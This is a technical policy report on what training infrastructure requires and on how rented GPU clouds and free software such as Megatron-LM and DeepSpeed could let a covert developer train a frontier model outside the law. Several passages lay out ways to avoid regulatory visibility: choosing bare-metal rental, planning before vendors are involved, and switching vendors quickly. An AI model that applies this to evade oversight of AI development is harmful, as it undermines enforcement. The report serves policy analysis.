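# Managed training platforms and GPU clouds as substitutes for in-house infrastructure teams

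## The infrastructure work behind a large training run, and who can do it

Managed training platforms and GPU clouds let a company train an AI model on machines it does not own and leave much of the engineering to the vendor. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. Training a large language model takes thousands of GPUs running for weeks in a cluster, a group of servers that work on one job over a fast shared network. Researchers design the model, while an infrastructure team sets up and runs the machines, the network, the storage and the software that spreads the work across the chips.

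Developers can now rent much of an infrastructure team's skill, or download it as free software. This affects how a government could enforce a limit on AI training. Here, a covert developer is a company, wealthy individual or criminal group that secretly trains a frontier model (one near the limit of what current AI can do) where the law bans such training or requires developers to declare it. Having to recruit experienced engineers first slows a covert developer down and adds people who could reveal the project. It needs fewer engineers if it can rent the work, but its vendors then know something about the project.

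### Measuring a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and the total over a run measures its size. Engineers estimate that total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct it takes about four more operations. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

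Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. It was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501 billion parameters that activates only 23.4 billion per token. Beam's pretraining, the long first phase of training, covered 23.8 trillion tokens and so took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3's.

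Chips never reach their rated speed in training, because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the rated speed that goes into the model's own computation. Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3. Reflection reached 21% in steady running and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The gap in MFU is not a direct measure of the engineers' skill, because Reflection's chips have more than twice the rated speed of Meta's. At 21% MFU, each of Reflection's GPUs does about 470 trillion useful operations a second, compared with about 400 trillion for Llama 3.

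Goodput is the share of paid GPU time that advances the run, after failures, restarts and waiting. It was 77% over the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other things for 1.7 days. Over the last 3.4 days, after a batch of fixes, it was 92.3%. Meta reports more than 90% for Llama 3, which it calls "effective training time". Companies define these measures differently, so comparing their figures requires some care. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) uses "goodput" for the productive output of a whole cluster and a separate ratio for a single job. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) adds a component for how long a job has all its chips available at once.

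Together these quantities give the length of a run:

time = training compute ÷ (number of GPUs × rated speed × MFU × goodput)

For Beam, with 6,144 GPUs each rated at 2,250 trillion operations a second, an MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77%, the formula gives about 20 days, close to the actual 21.9. A team that reaches half the MFU needs twice the GPU time to train the same model. A rich covert developer can therefore make up for some missing skill by buying more GPU time, as long as its run makes progress at all.

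### Why failures grow with scale

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning the GPUs exchange results after every step and none can continue until all have finished. If one GPU fails, thousands of others have to stop, and the job has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. If each GPU fails independently at the same small rate, a cluster of a thousand GPUs stops a thousand times as often as a single GPU would.

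The figures people usually cite come from Llama 3 and are now two years old. During 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned for maintenance or configuration changes. Meta attributes about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. These unexpected interruptions occurred about every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs would have one about once a day.

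Smaller runs fit that rate fairly well. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, analyses a 504-GPU cluster on which the Korean developer Upstage trained its model Solar Open. The cluster went down 14 times in 55 days, or once every 3.9 days, where Llama 3's rate would give once every 4.2. The K2 team's *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that hardware trouble came almost every week while training the 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. Beam's job went through 103 recoveries in about 20 days of running, or five a day, where Llama 3's rate would give three. Failures still interrupt runs on newer chips.

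At the largest scale, restarting the whole cluster after each failure can take up more than half of the running time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a Meta cluster of that size suffers a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart. With a 10-minute restart, the cluster trains for only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. They divide the cluster into groups and restart only the group with the broken part while the others keep training, which raises the share to 80%. Few companies could write such software, but covert developers are unlikely to have enough GPUs to need it.

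A covert developer can make failures easier to handle by training on a smaller cluster for longer. The total number of failures depends on how many GPU-days the run takes, so it stays about the same, but the failures come further apart. On 2,048 GPUs, Beam's pretraining would have lasted about 66 days, with the same hundred or so failures at fewer than two a day. Reflection puts the total time lost to a typical restart at roughly an hour, most of which the job spends getting back to full speed. Losing five hours a day is serious, but a small team can bear losing one or two, even if a restart sometimes has to wait until somebody wakes up.

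### The jobs, in order

The work begins with getting machines and finding out which ones work reliably. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection describes stress-testing the GPUs, main processor and connections of every new or repaired server for two to two and a half hours before it joins the cluster. The company then uses the best 16 of the 18 servers in each rack and keeps the other two as spares. K2's developers kept four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use. Many companies employ hardware engineers and data-centre technicians who can do this work.

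Building the network takes rarer experience. Each GPU in one of Reflection's racks can exchange data with the others in that rack at 0.9 terabytes a second in each direction, but between racks the rate is 0.05 terabytes (400 gigabits) a second. Meta's network for Llama 3 connected 24,000 GPUs through three layers of switches. Training produces a few very heavy data streams, which standard methods spread poorly across the cables, so Meta's engineers split each stream into 16 and changed how the switches distribute them.

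Storage has to feed data to every server and absorb sudden bursts of checkpoint writes. For Llama 3, Meta used a 240-petabyte storage system on 7,500 servers. Some faults also stay hidden until the full cluster runs. Upstage and its partners had tested Solar Open's setup on two to four servers without major trouble, but on 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, the training program was meant to read large continuous blocks, but the storage system received many small, scattered requests instead. Neither the storage measurements nor the program's logs revealed this on their own. After the model developers, the cluster operators and the storage vendor put their measurements on one timeline and fixed the cause, loading took less than eight minutes.

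The next layer is the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, usually Slurm or Kubernetes. It must give a training job all the servers it needs or none, because a job that needs 60 and gets 59 can't start, and the 59 sit idle. A good systems administrator can set this up. Reflection went further and wrote its own scheduler on top of Kubernetes. This scheduler places closely linked parts of the model in the same rack and displaces less important jobs when a server fails.

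Then the developer has to split the model across GPUs. At two bytes each, Llama 3's parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's GPUs held 80. Meta divided the matrices inside each layer among the eight GPUs of a server (tensor parallelism), divided the sequence of layers into 16 stages (pipeline parallelism), and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different data (data parallelism), for a total of 16,384 GPUs. It also split very long texts across GPUs. The parts that exchange the most data stay inside a server, where the connections are fastest. This work requires understanding the model's mathematics, the chip's memory and the network together, and is probably the scarcest skill on the list. Free training stacks such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed contain the basic machinery, and Reflection's own framework began as a version of Megatron-LM. Tuning can still make training faster.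 Reflection's engineers cut the time per step by 10% by replacing one routine that was slowing communication between GPUs.

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost at each failure. The Young/Daly model, a standard rule that Lablup also uses as its reference, puts the best interval at about the square root of 2 × the time one save takes × the average time between failures. If a save halts the run for a minute, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs with one failure a day should save about every 55 minutes. With the same save time, Llama 3's cluster would have had to save every 19 minutes. Beam's pretraining checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, and Reflection built a service that writes them in the background so that the GPUs hardly pause. Competent distributed-systems programmers can do this work, and a cruder version lowers goodput without endangering the model.

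Finding faults takes more judgment. When a network card failed at Reflection, the job hung without an error message. A slow chip may also produce no error, and it holds up all the others. Lablup compared 751 measurements with ten known GPU failures and found that none of the measurements stood out consistently. Silent data corruption, in which a chip computes wrong numbers and keeps running, is worse still. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from numerical problems of this kind. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in searches that took from several hours to several days.

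Automation now handles much of the routine work. While Meta trained OPT-175B, released in 2022, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months on about a thousand GPUs, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. With Llama 3, on sixteen times as many GPUs, Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. A covert developer would have to write its own automation or use a vendor's.

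Finally, people have to watch the run. Reflection kept two engineers on call at all times in 24-hour shifts, with a handover meeting and a shared logbook of every failure and fix. They received an alert when the job did not recover by itself or when the loss, the measure of the model's error, suddenly jumped. A jump can come from a faulty chip, bad data or a badly chosen training setting, so the infrastructure team needs the researchers to help find the cause.

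The rest of a training project is research, data and evaluation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* treats filtering the training text, choosing the model size and designing the training recipe as separate tasks from the infrastructure. After pretraining, the model goes through several rounds of further training on human feedback, and testing. Renting a cluster provides none of this. Research and infrastructure work do sometimes overlap. Reflection halved the size of one building block of Beam's attention mechanism, partly because a standard routine gave wrong results at the larger size on its new chips, and checked that quality did not suffer. Researchers without an infrastructure engineer might have spent a long time looking for that error in their own design.

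### Four ways to get the work done

A developer can do all the infrastructure work itself, as Meta did for Llama 3 with its own servers, scheduler, file system and network design. Or it can rent bare metal, meaning physical servers with little or no software. The vendor buys, houses and powers the machines and replaces broken parts, but the customer has to work out which parts are broken.

In a managed cluster, the vendor also runs the scheduler, tests the hardware and replaces failed machines. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe, whose main business is renting out GPUs, sell this service. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the infrastructure and its control software to Crusoe, assigns workloads and applications to the customer, and divides responsibility for the layers in between. In its managed version of Slurm, Crusoe installs the scheduler, login machines and shared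 file system. CoreWeave operates the storage systems but leaves the customer to organise and protect the data in them.

A training API takes over the most infrastructure work. The customer sends data and training instructions, and the vendor runs the distributed training. Thinking Machines offers one called Tinker. The customer writes a simple script that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company splits up the model and deals with any hardware failures. Tinker fine-tunes existing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a covert developer cannot use it to pretrain a model of its own design.

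Contracts vary, but the usual division looks like this:

| Job | Own staff and machines | Bare-metal rental | Managed cluster | Training API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining and testing machines | Developer | Vendor supplies, developer tests | Vendor | Vendor |
| Network | Developer | Vendor installs, developer tunes | Mostly vendor | Vendor |
| Storage | Developer | Mostly developer | Vendor runs it, developer manages the data | Vendor |
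| Scheduling | Developer | Developer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Splitting the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Vendor |
| Checkpoints | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer requests, vendor saves |
| Finding faults | Developer | Developer finds, vendor replaces parts | Vendor for hardware, developer for software | Vendor |
| Watching the run | Developer | Developer | Vendor watches machines, developer watches the loss | Vendor watches machines, developer watches the loss |

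Real projects draw on more than one column. Reflection's provider repaired power faults and its partners fixed its storage, but Reflection still wrote its own scheduler, repair system and checkpoint service.

### What a covert developer would ask

A covert developer would first want to know how many specialists each option saves. Bare-metal rental mainly removes the need for technicians and builders, who are not hard to find. A managed cluster also removes the need for network, storage and scheduling engineers, and much of the night work. The developer still has to split the model across GPUs, which free software helps with, and monitor the run. Reflection's two people on call are the minimum for monitoring, and a sustainable three-week rota probably needs at least six. A training API removes nearly all the infrastructure jobs, but the developer can do only what the vendor supports.

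It would also want to know which outsiders learn of the project, and on this question the order roughly reverses. Even a developer with its own machines has a chip supplier and a power company. When Llama 3's GPUs all paused or restarted together, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts. A bare-metal vendor knows how many GPUs the customer rents and for how long. The vendor of a training API receives the training data and the instructions.

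Managed clusters lie in between, and the Solar Open cluster shows how much their operators can see. Five organisations ran it and pooled their measurements: SK Telecom (cloud operations), Upstage (the model), Lablup (scheduling software), NVIDIA (hardware) and VAST Data (storage). From GPU activity and storage traffic, Lablup could distinguish loading, training and saving, and it detected 523 checkpoints automatically. The interval between checkpoints changed when Upstage moved to longer training texts. A vendor with the same measurements could recognise a large training run without opening customer files. To connect the run with a person, it would also have to identify its customer, a duty that banks call know your customer (KYC).

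## Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed: free software that splits a model across GPUs

Even on a managed cluster, the customer has to split its model across the GPUs. Most developers do this with a training stack, free software that divides the model and its data and runs the training. NVIDIA published Megatron-LM in 2019 and now develops its central part as a library called Megatron Core. Microsoft's DeepSpeed followed in 2020. Meta engineers who work on PyTorch, the library in which most AI models are written, released TorchTitan in 2024. Arcee, a company of 30 people, trained its largest model on a modified TorchTitan. A covert developer can download all three packages, so the number of specialists it has to hire depends on how much of the specialists' knowledge is already built into the software.

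### Why one GPU is not enough

A model takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. Developers usually do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which occupy two bytes each, and keep a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small corrections don't get lost in rounding. Engineers call this mixed-precision training. After each step, a rule called the optimizer corrects the parameters. It works from the gradient, a measure of how the model's error changes with each parameter. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the bytes per parameter:

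- 2 for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for the 32-bit copy
- 8 for Adam's two running averages

At 16 bytes each, 70 billion parameters need 1,120 gigabytes of memory. An H100, NVIDIA's main training chip of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 gigabytes, so this data alone fills 14 of them. Some developers also keep the gradients in 32 bits, which raises the total to 18 bytes per parameter. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure for Llama 405B.

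Activations come on top. These are the intermediate results that a GPU computes on the way from input to output and needs again when it works out the gradients. They grow with the amount of text in process. For Llama 405B with texts of 8,000 tokens, Yan and colleagues put them at 5.6 terabytes, in addition to 7.3 terabytes for everything else. A GPU can save memory by throwing most activations away and recomputing them when it needs them, which costs about a third more arithmetic. (The usual name for this is activation checkpointing, but it has nothing to do with the saved checkpoints from which a run restarts.)

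### ZeRO: storing each number only once

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds the whole model and processes its own share of the text, and the GPUs average their gradients after each step to keep the copies identical. With a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU would need all 1,120 gigabytes, mostly to store numbers that every other GPU also stores. DeepSpeed removes these duplicates with ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), which has three stages, each including the one before.

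Stage 1 divides the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter, which hold the 32-bit copy and the two averages, among the GPUs. With 64 GPUs, each stores this data for one sixty-fourth of the parameters, updates only those parameters, and sends the new values to the others. Stage 2 also divides the gradients. As soon as a layer's gradients are ready, the GPUs send them to whichever GPU updates those parameters and delete their own copies. Stage 3 divides the parameters as well. Just before a layer runs, each GPU collects that layer's parameters from the others, then discards them after use. It does this twice per step, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

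The table gives the memory per GPU, excluding activations, for a model with P parameters on N GPUs. It also gives the number of values each GPU exchanges per parameter.

| Method | Memory per GPU (bytes) | 70 billion parameters on 64 GPUs | Values exchanged per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 16P | 1,120 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4P + 12P/N | 293 GB | 2 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2P + 14P/N | 155 GB | 2 |
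| ZeRO stage 3 | 16P/N | 17.5 GB | 3 |

Stages 1 and 2 require no extra communication, because GPUs already average gradients in two exchanges, first adding them up in pieces and then passing the finished pieces around. Stage 3 raises the traffic by half. For the 70-billion-parameter model, traffic rises from 280 to 420 gigabytes per GPU for each batch of text. But the model then fits on 80-gigabyte GPUs with more than 60 gigabytes left on each for activations, and researchers don't have to rewrite it. PyTorch has its own version of stage 3, called fully sharded data parallel, which TorchTitan uses by default.

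ZeRO becomes less efficient as a developer adds GPUs to finish sooner. The amount of text per step usually stays fixed, because the model learns less per token when steps are very large. Each GPU then has less to compute but still has to collect all the parameters. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues measured this on a 175-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). With stage 3 alone, training on 300 billion tokens would have taken 90 days on 384 GPUs, 74 days on 768, and still 74 days on 1,536. With Megatron's combination of methods, it would have taken 84, 43 and 23 days on the same numbers of GPUs. Most of the team worked at NVIDIA, and they did not test ZeRO together with other methods, which DeepSpeed allows. Still, the comparison shows why large runs rarely rely on stage 3 alone across the whole cluster.

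### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Megatron's own contribution, which *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced, is a way to divide the matrices inside a layer so that the GPUs rarely have to talk to each other. Part of each layer computes Y = GeLU(XA) and then Z = YB. X is the incoming data, A and B are matrices of parameters, and GeLU is a function that changes each number separately. With two GPUs, the procedure is:

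1. Divide A by columns into A₁ and A₂. One GPU computes Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and the other Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂), without any exchange.
2. Divide B by rows into B₁ and B₂. The GPUs compute Y₁B₁ and Y₂B₂, again separately.
3. Add the two results, since Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂. Only this step needs communication.

Splitting A by rows instead would force the GPUs to exchange results before GeLU, because GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. Attention, the other part of the layer, consists of separate "heads" that the GPUs can divide among themselves. Each layer therefore needs two sums across the GPUs in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

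Tensor parallelism works best inside a server because it moves so much data between GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues give the traffic per GPU and layer as 8bsh(t − 1)/t values, where b is the number of texts processed at once, s their length in tokens, h the width of the model and t the number of GPUs that share the layer. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. With one text of 8,192 tokens and eight GPUs, the traffic per GPU is about 0.94 gigabytes for each layer, at two bytes per value.

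Pipeline parallelism sends much less data. It gives each group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers, and a group only has to pass its output to the next. In the same example, that is 0.13 gigabytes per boundary in each direction, little enough for the slower network between servers. However, some GPUs sit idle during each step, because later groups must wait for the first results and earlier groups run out of work near the end. Developers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into m microbatches that follow each other through the p stages. The idle time, or "bubble", then equals (p − 1)/m of the working time. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, it is 7/32, or 22%. Megatron can reduce this further by giving each GPU several separate runs of layers instead of one. With v runs per GPU, the bubble shrinks by a factor of v, but the traffic between stages grows by the same factor.

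Combining the methods also makes the 70-billion-parameter model fit. Splitting every layer across the eight GPUs of a server leaves 140 gigabytes per GPU, which is too much. Adding two pipeline stages halves that to 70 gigabytes, so one copy of the model occupies 16 GPUs and four copies fit on 64. Applying ZeRO stage 1 across the four copies reduces it to 31 gigabytes, which fits comfortably, as did stage 3 with 17.5 gigabytes. The choice between the two layouts therefore depends on which is faster. That varies with the network, the length of the texts and the batch size, and working it out is the hard part of the job.

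### Expert and context parallelism

Most large models since 2024 are mixture-of-experts models, which need another kind of split. A typical layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, because each token passes through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. All the experts take up memory, including those a token doesn't use. Splitting each expert with tensor parallelism works badly, because its matrices are already small and GPUs handle small matrices inefficiently.

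Expert parallelism places whole experts on different GPUs. The router chooses the experts for each token, and the GPUs send the token to those experts and return the results. Every GPU may have to send data to every other GPU twice per layer in both the forward and backward passes. According to Yan and colleagues, this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 if nobody optimizes it. The time depends heavily on how the GPUs are connected. If 64 H100s share the experts, tokens have to travel between eight servers. In NVIDIA's newer GB200 racks, a single fast network connects 72 GPUs, so the tokens stay within the rack.

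Context parallelism gives each GPU one stretch of a long document. The GPUs exchange data only during attention, where each token draws on earlier ones. This reduces the memory needed for activations but not for parameters. Yan and colleagues recommend it for texts of about 8,000 tokens or more and advise against it below 4,000, where the overhead usually exceeds the benefit. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that context parallelism made it possible to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of 262,144 tokens with only eight H100s.

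Combining methods can multiply the number of GPUs needed. Older frameworks needed at least 64 GPUs to split the text eight ways and the experts eight ways. Megatron Core can do both on the same eight GPUs because it lets attention and expert layers use different layouts.

### How fast the software is

The first results are on chips several generations old. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with Megatron's tensor parallelism, each GPU ran at about 5 trillion floating-point operations a second (TFLOPS), less than 5% of its peak speed. With ZeRO stage 2, and tensor parallelism only inside servers, they ran a 100-billion-parameter model on 400 V100 GPUs at more than 38 TFLOPS each, about 30% of peak. Two years later, Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s at 163 TFLOPS each, which they report as 52% of peak. That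 figure includes the work of recomputing activations, which model FLOPs utilization (MFU) excludes. Without that work, the figure is about 39%, close to what Meta later reached with Llama 3.

For current chips, NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists Megatron speeds with June 2026 software, and Yan and colleagues give figures from March. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-Training* describes tests of TorchTitan on a cluster run by the neocloud Nebius, and PyTorch's *SuperOffload* covers a recent addition to DeepSpeed. These sources give no MFU for the runs below. The last column shows each run's speed divided by the chip's rating for the main number format. The 8-bit ratings are 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 and about 5,000 for the GB200 and GB300, and the 16-bit ratings are half as high.

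| Software | Model | GPUs | Format | TFLOPS per GPU | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron | Llama 3.1 405B | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 822 | 42% | NVIDIA |
| Megatron | Llama 3.1 405B | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 2,646 | 53% | NVIDIA |
| Megatron | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 19% | Yan and colleagues |
| Megatron | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% | Yan and colleagues |
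| Megatron | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,292 | 26% | NVIDIA |
| Megatron | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,648 | 33% | NVIDIA |
| TorchTitan | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 B200 | 16-bit, experts 8-bit | about 200 | about 9% | PyTorch |
| DeepSpeed | Fine-tuning, 14 to 20 billion parameters | 1 GH200 | 16-bit | up to 600 | up to 61% | PyTorch |

The TorchTitan row is an estimate. PyTorch reports 918 tokens a second, which makes sense only as a rate per GPU. At the usual six operations per active parameter for each token, that is about 200 TFLOPS. The DeepSpeed row is hardly comparable with the others, since fine-tuning on one chip avoids the network. A GH200 can move part of the training state into the ordinary memory next to the GPU, so four of them can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepSpeed is still actively developed and gained new support for AMD's GPUs in May 2026, but pretraining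 records now come mostly from Megatron.

Much of the recent progress came from software, so a covert developer gets those gains by downloading the next version. On the GB300, Megatron's speed with DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,088 TFLOPS in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*. The GB200 reaches 1,292 TFLOPS with the June software, so the newer chip accounts for a gain of less than a third. NVIDIA credits a single generation of hardware with a nearly threefold gain, but it compares the GB300's June result with an old GB200 result of 606 TFLOPS. NVIDIA also reports that its engineers' contributions made TorchTitan about six times faster on the GB300.

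A team using this software should not expect to match the speeds in the table. In the runs behind NVIDIA's mixture-of-experts results from March, the software forced an equal share of tokens on every expert, while a real router overloads some experts and leaves others idle. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ATTUNE* that engineers at Amazon who moved two vendors' benchmark recipes to their own software got only 58–60% of the published speed.

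### What comes with the download

A recipe is the full set of choices behind a training run: how to split the model, how much text to process at once, which activations to recompute and which low-level routines to use. NVIDIA publishes one for each of its benchmarks. Its recipe for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200s uses four pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, and spreads the experts over 64 GPUs. PyTorch and Nebius have released their complete launch scripts for the 671-billion-parameter model. Fan and colleagues run a public leaderboard, OpenRecipes, with more than 60 tested recipes for over 20 models, but these are for fine-tuning on fairly short texts and would need changes for pretraining.

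The packages also contain work that few people could do themselves. Kernels, the small programs that run directly on the GPU, are the best example. DeepSeek wrote and gave away DeepEP, a library that speeds up the exchange of tokens between experts. In PyTorch's test, switching it on made training 32% faster. TorchTitan includes a recorder that helps engineers find out why a job has hung. It also keeps the model code separate from the code that splits the model across GPUs, so researchers can change one without understanding the other.

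Two Megatron features would be especially useful to a covert developer. Megatron saves checkpoints in a form that does not depend on how the model was split, so a run can restart with a different split on a different number of GPUs. A developer that had to leave one vendor in a hurry could therefore continue with another. Megatron can also simulate a large cluster on a single GPU to check whether a split fits in memory, so the developer could do much of the planning before any vendor knows about the project.

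### Choosing the layout, and what experts still gain

Someone still has to choose the layout, meaning how the model is split across GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues found that poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism halved the speed. *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the AI company Hugging Face of 3,306 layouts for Llama models on up to 512 H100s. Nearly half ran out of memory, and the test cost about $469,000. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), on a Chinese model, estimates that experts need seven days to tune the layout for each new combination of model and cluster.

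The usual rules for splitting a model across GPUs don't always give the fastest training. Megatron's standard advice is to use tensor parallelism across all the GPUs in a server before adding pipeline stages. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), a tuning program instead chose four-way tensor parallelism with four pipeline stages for a 39-billion-parameter model, and training ran 17% faster. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a training run that used TorchTitan's code for the expert layers but turned expert parallelism off. It slowed training because the long texts already gave each GPU plenty to do.

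Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence on the value of tuning. They had an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude models, improve existing training recipes. The agent launched short runs, looked for the bottleneck and changed one setting at a time. On four recipes that NVIDIA had already tuned for the same chips, it raised MFU by 7–26%. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 70B on 64 H100s, where MFU rose from 36.4% to 46.0% after the agent dropped context parallelism and switched to a newer attention kernel. That search used 133 GPU-hours, or about two hours on the cluster.

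Gains were much larger when the recipe had been written for a different purpose or different hardware. The agent made a MiniMax-M2 recipe 2.6 times as fast after it had been written for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on twice as many GPUs. A GLM-4.5 recipe written for H100s gained 34% on newer chips. One vendor benchmark gained 7%, and another gained nothing. On Amazon's own jobs, which its experts had already tuned, the average improvement was 1.7-fold. That result probably overstates the tool's benefit, since Amazon developed it on those same models, but it shows that having experts does not guarantee a good recipe.

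A covert developer that copies a recipe for a similar model on the same chips would therefore lose perhaps a fifth of the possible speed, or less. For a model of Beam's size on 2,048 GPUs, a 26% gain in speed would shorten the run from 66 days to about 52, which is useful, but a patient developer can do without it. Copying a recipe that doesn't suit the model or chips could more than double the training time.

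The tools that find a better layout are also free. Meta's AutoParallel compares the possible ways to divide every operation in the model and picks the most efficient combination in less than four minutes. In 14 comparisons with expert recipes for TorchTitan, it was faster in nine, by up to 18.3%, and within 3.6% in the other five. Wang and colleagues found that when texts grew from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, a new layout ran 51% faster than the original one. AutoParallel does not choose pipeline stages, and neither tool's tests on public models used more than 128 GPUs, so a run on thousands would still need some manual work.

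Amazon has also released its agent's instructions, though the same agent achieved most of the improvement on two test models without them. Using a hosted AI model for this would send the training settings and error logs to an AI company, another vendor that could notice the project. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own machines would avoid that.

### New chips and wrong numbers

New hardware changes which problems matter. When working on DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, Yan and colleagues spent most of their effort hiding the time that tokens take to travel between servers. On GB200s that problem disappeared, but the GPUs were so fast that the CPUs could not hand them work quickly enough, and the fixes for one chip were of little use on the other. Software support for new features also arrives gradually. PyTorch and Nebius wanted to use 8-bit numbers throughout DeepSeek-V3 on their B200s,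 but the software could not yet combine them with tensor parallelism outside the expert layers. Training of the Korean model A.X K1 ran slower than its engineers had estimated, and they fixed this by rearranging the layout, moving to 8-bit numbers and merging some calculations, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

A slow run shows up in the speed figures, but training can also go wrong without any error message. Fan and colleagues describe a Megatron option that looks like a communication setting but also makes the GPUs add up gradients less exactly. Another option speeds up mixture-of-experts models by dropping tokens when an expert is full. They built automatic checks against such mistakes and tested them with deliberate faults. The checks caught all 29 forbidden settings and all five coding errors that affected the model's output at the first step, but missed all nine errors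 that only affected how the parameters changed afterwards, such as skipping the exchange of gradients. A run with one of those errors could use weeks of GPU time before anyone noticed.

Low-precision formats need the same care. The PyTorch team confirmed that its 8-bit training learns as well as 16-bit training, but only over 1,500 steps on a 16-billion-parameter model, and a full pretraining run lasts much longer. In very large models, values inside the attention layers can also grow without limit until training collapses. In reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them may send the same token to different experts. Megatron includes a remedy for each of these two problems, but someone has to recognise the problem to know which remedy to use.

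Nobody seems to have measured how many specialists this work takes. Most of it comes up before the training run or when something breaks, so one or two experienced people could probably cover it for a developer that uses a well-known model design and chips with published recipes. A developer with a new design or uncommon chips would need more.

### What a regulator can see

Downloading a training stack leaves almost no trace. DeepSpeed is a public package on PyPI, the standard download site for Python software, and anyone can copy TorchTitan and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM from the code-sharing site GitHub. Their open-source licences let anyone use and change the software without registering or saying what they train. The sites may log an internet address, but the entry looks the same for a student with one GPU as for a company with thousands. A developer can also get a copy from someone else and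 install it on machines with no internet connection.

Renting GPUs, unlike downloading free software, creates a continuing relationship between provider and user. A GPU cloud bills its customers and can cut them off, and a law can require it to keep and report records. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta have no comparable information to report about the users of their free software, even if they wanted to help.

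Paid support is the main exception. NVIDIA's AI Enterprise subscription includes help with its NeMo framework, which builds on Megatron Core. NVIDIA would have a record of any subscriber, but the software works without a subscription. To get free help with a bug, users normally describe their model, chips and error message on GitHub, where anyone can read them. A covert developer would have to use a false name and leave out revealing details, or solve the problem alone. Either would slow its work but give a regulator little to go on.

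Governments could try to stop the publication of new versions, but existing copies would keep working, and they are already good enough to train large models on the chips they were written for. They would become less useful gradually, as new chips came out that they did not support well. A ban would also harm thousands of universities and companies that use the software legally.

Free software also affects how much GPU vendors can see. A developer that can split its own model doesn't need a training API. If it also has staff who can run a scheduler and find broken machines, it can rent bare metal and avoid the detailed monitoring of a managed cluster, though it still has to get the GPUs from someone.

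## Imbue and Reka: small teams on rented machines in 2023 and 2024

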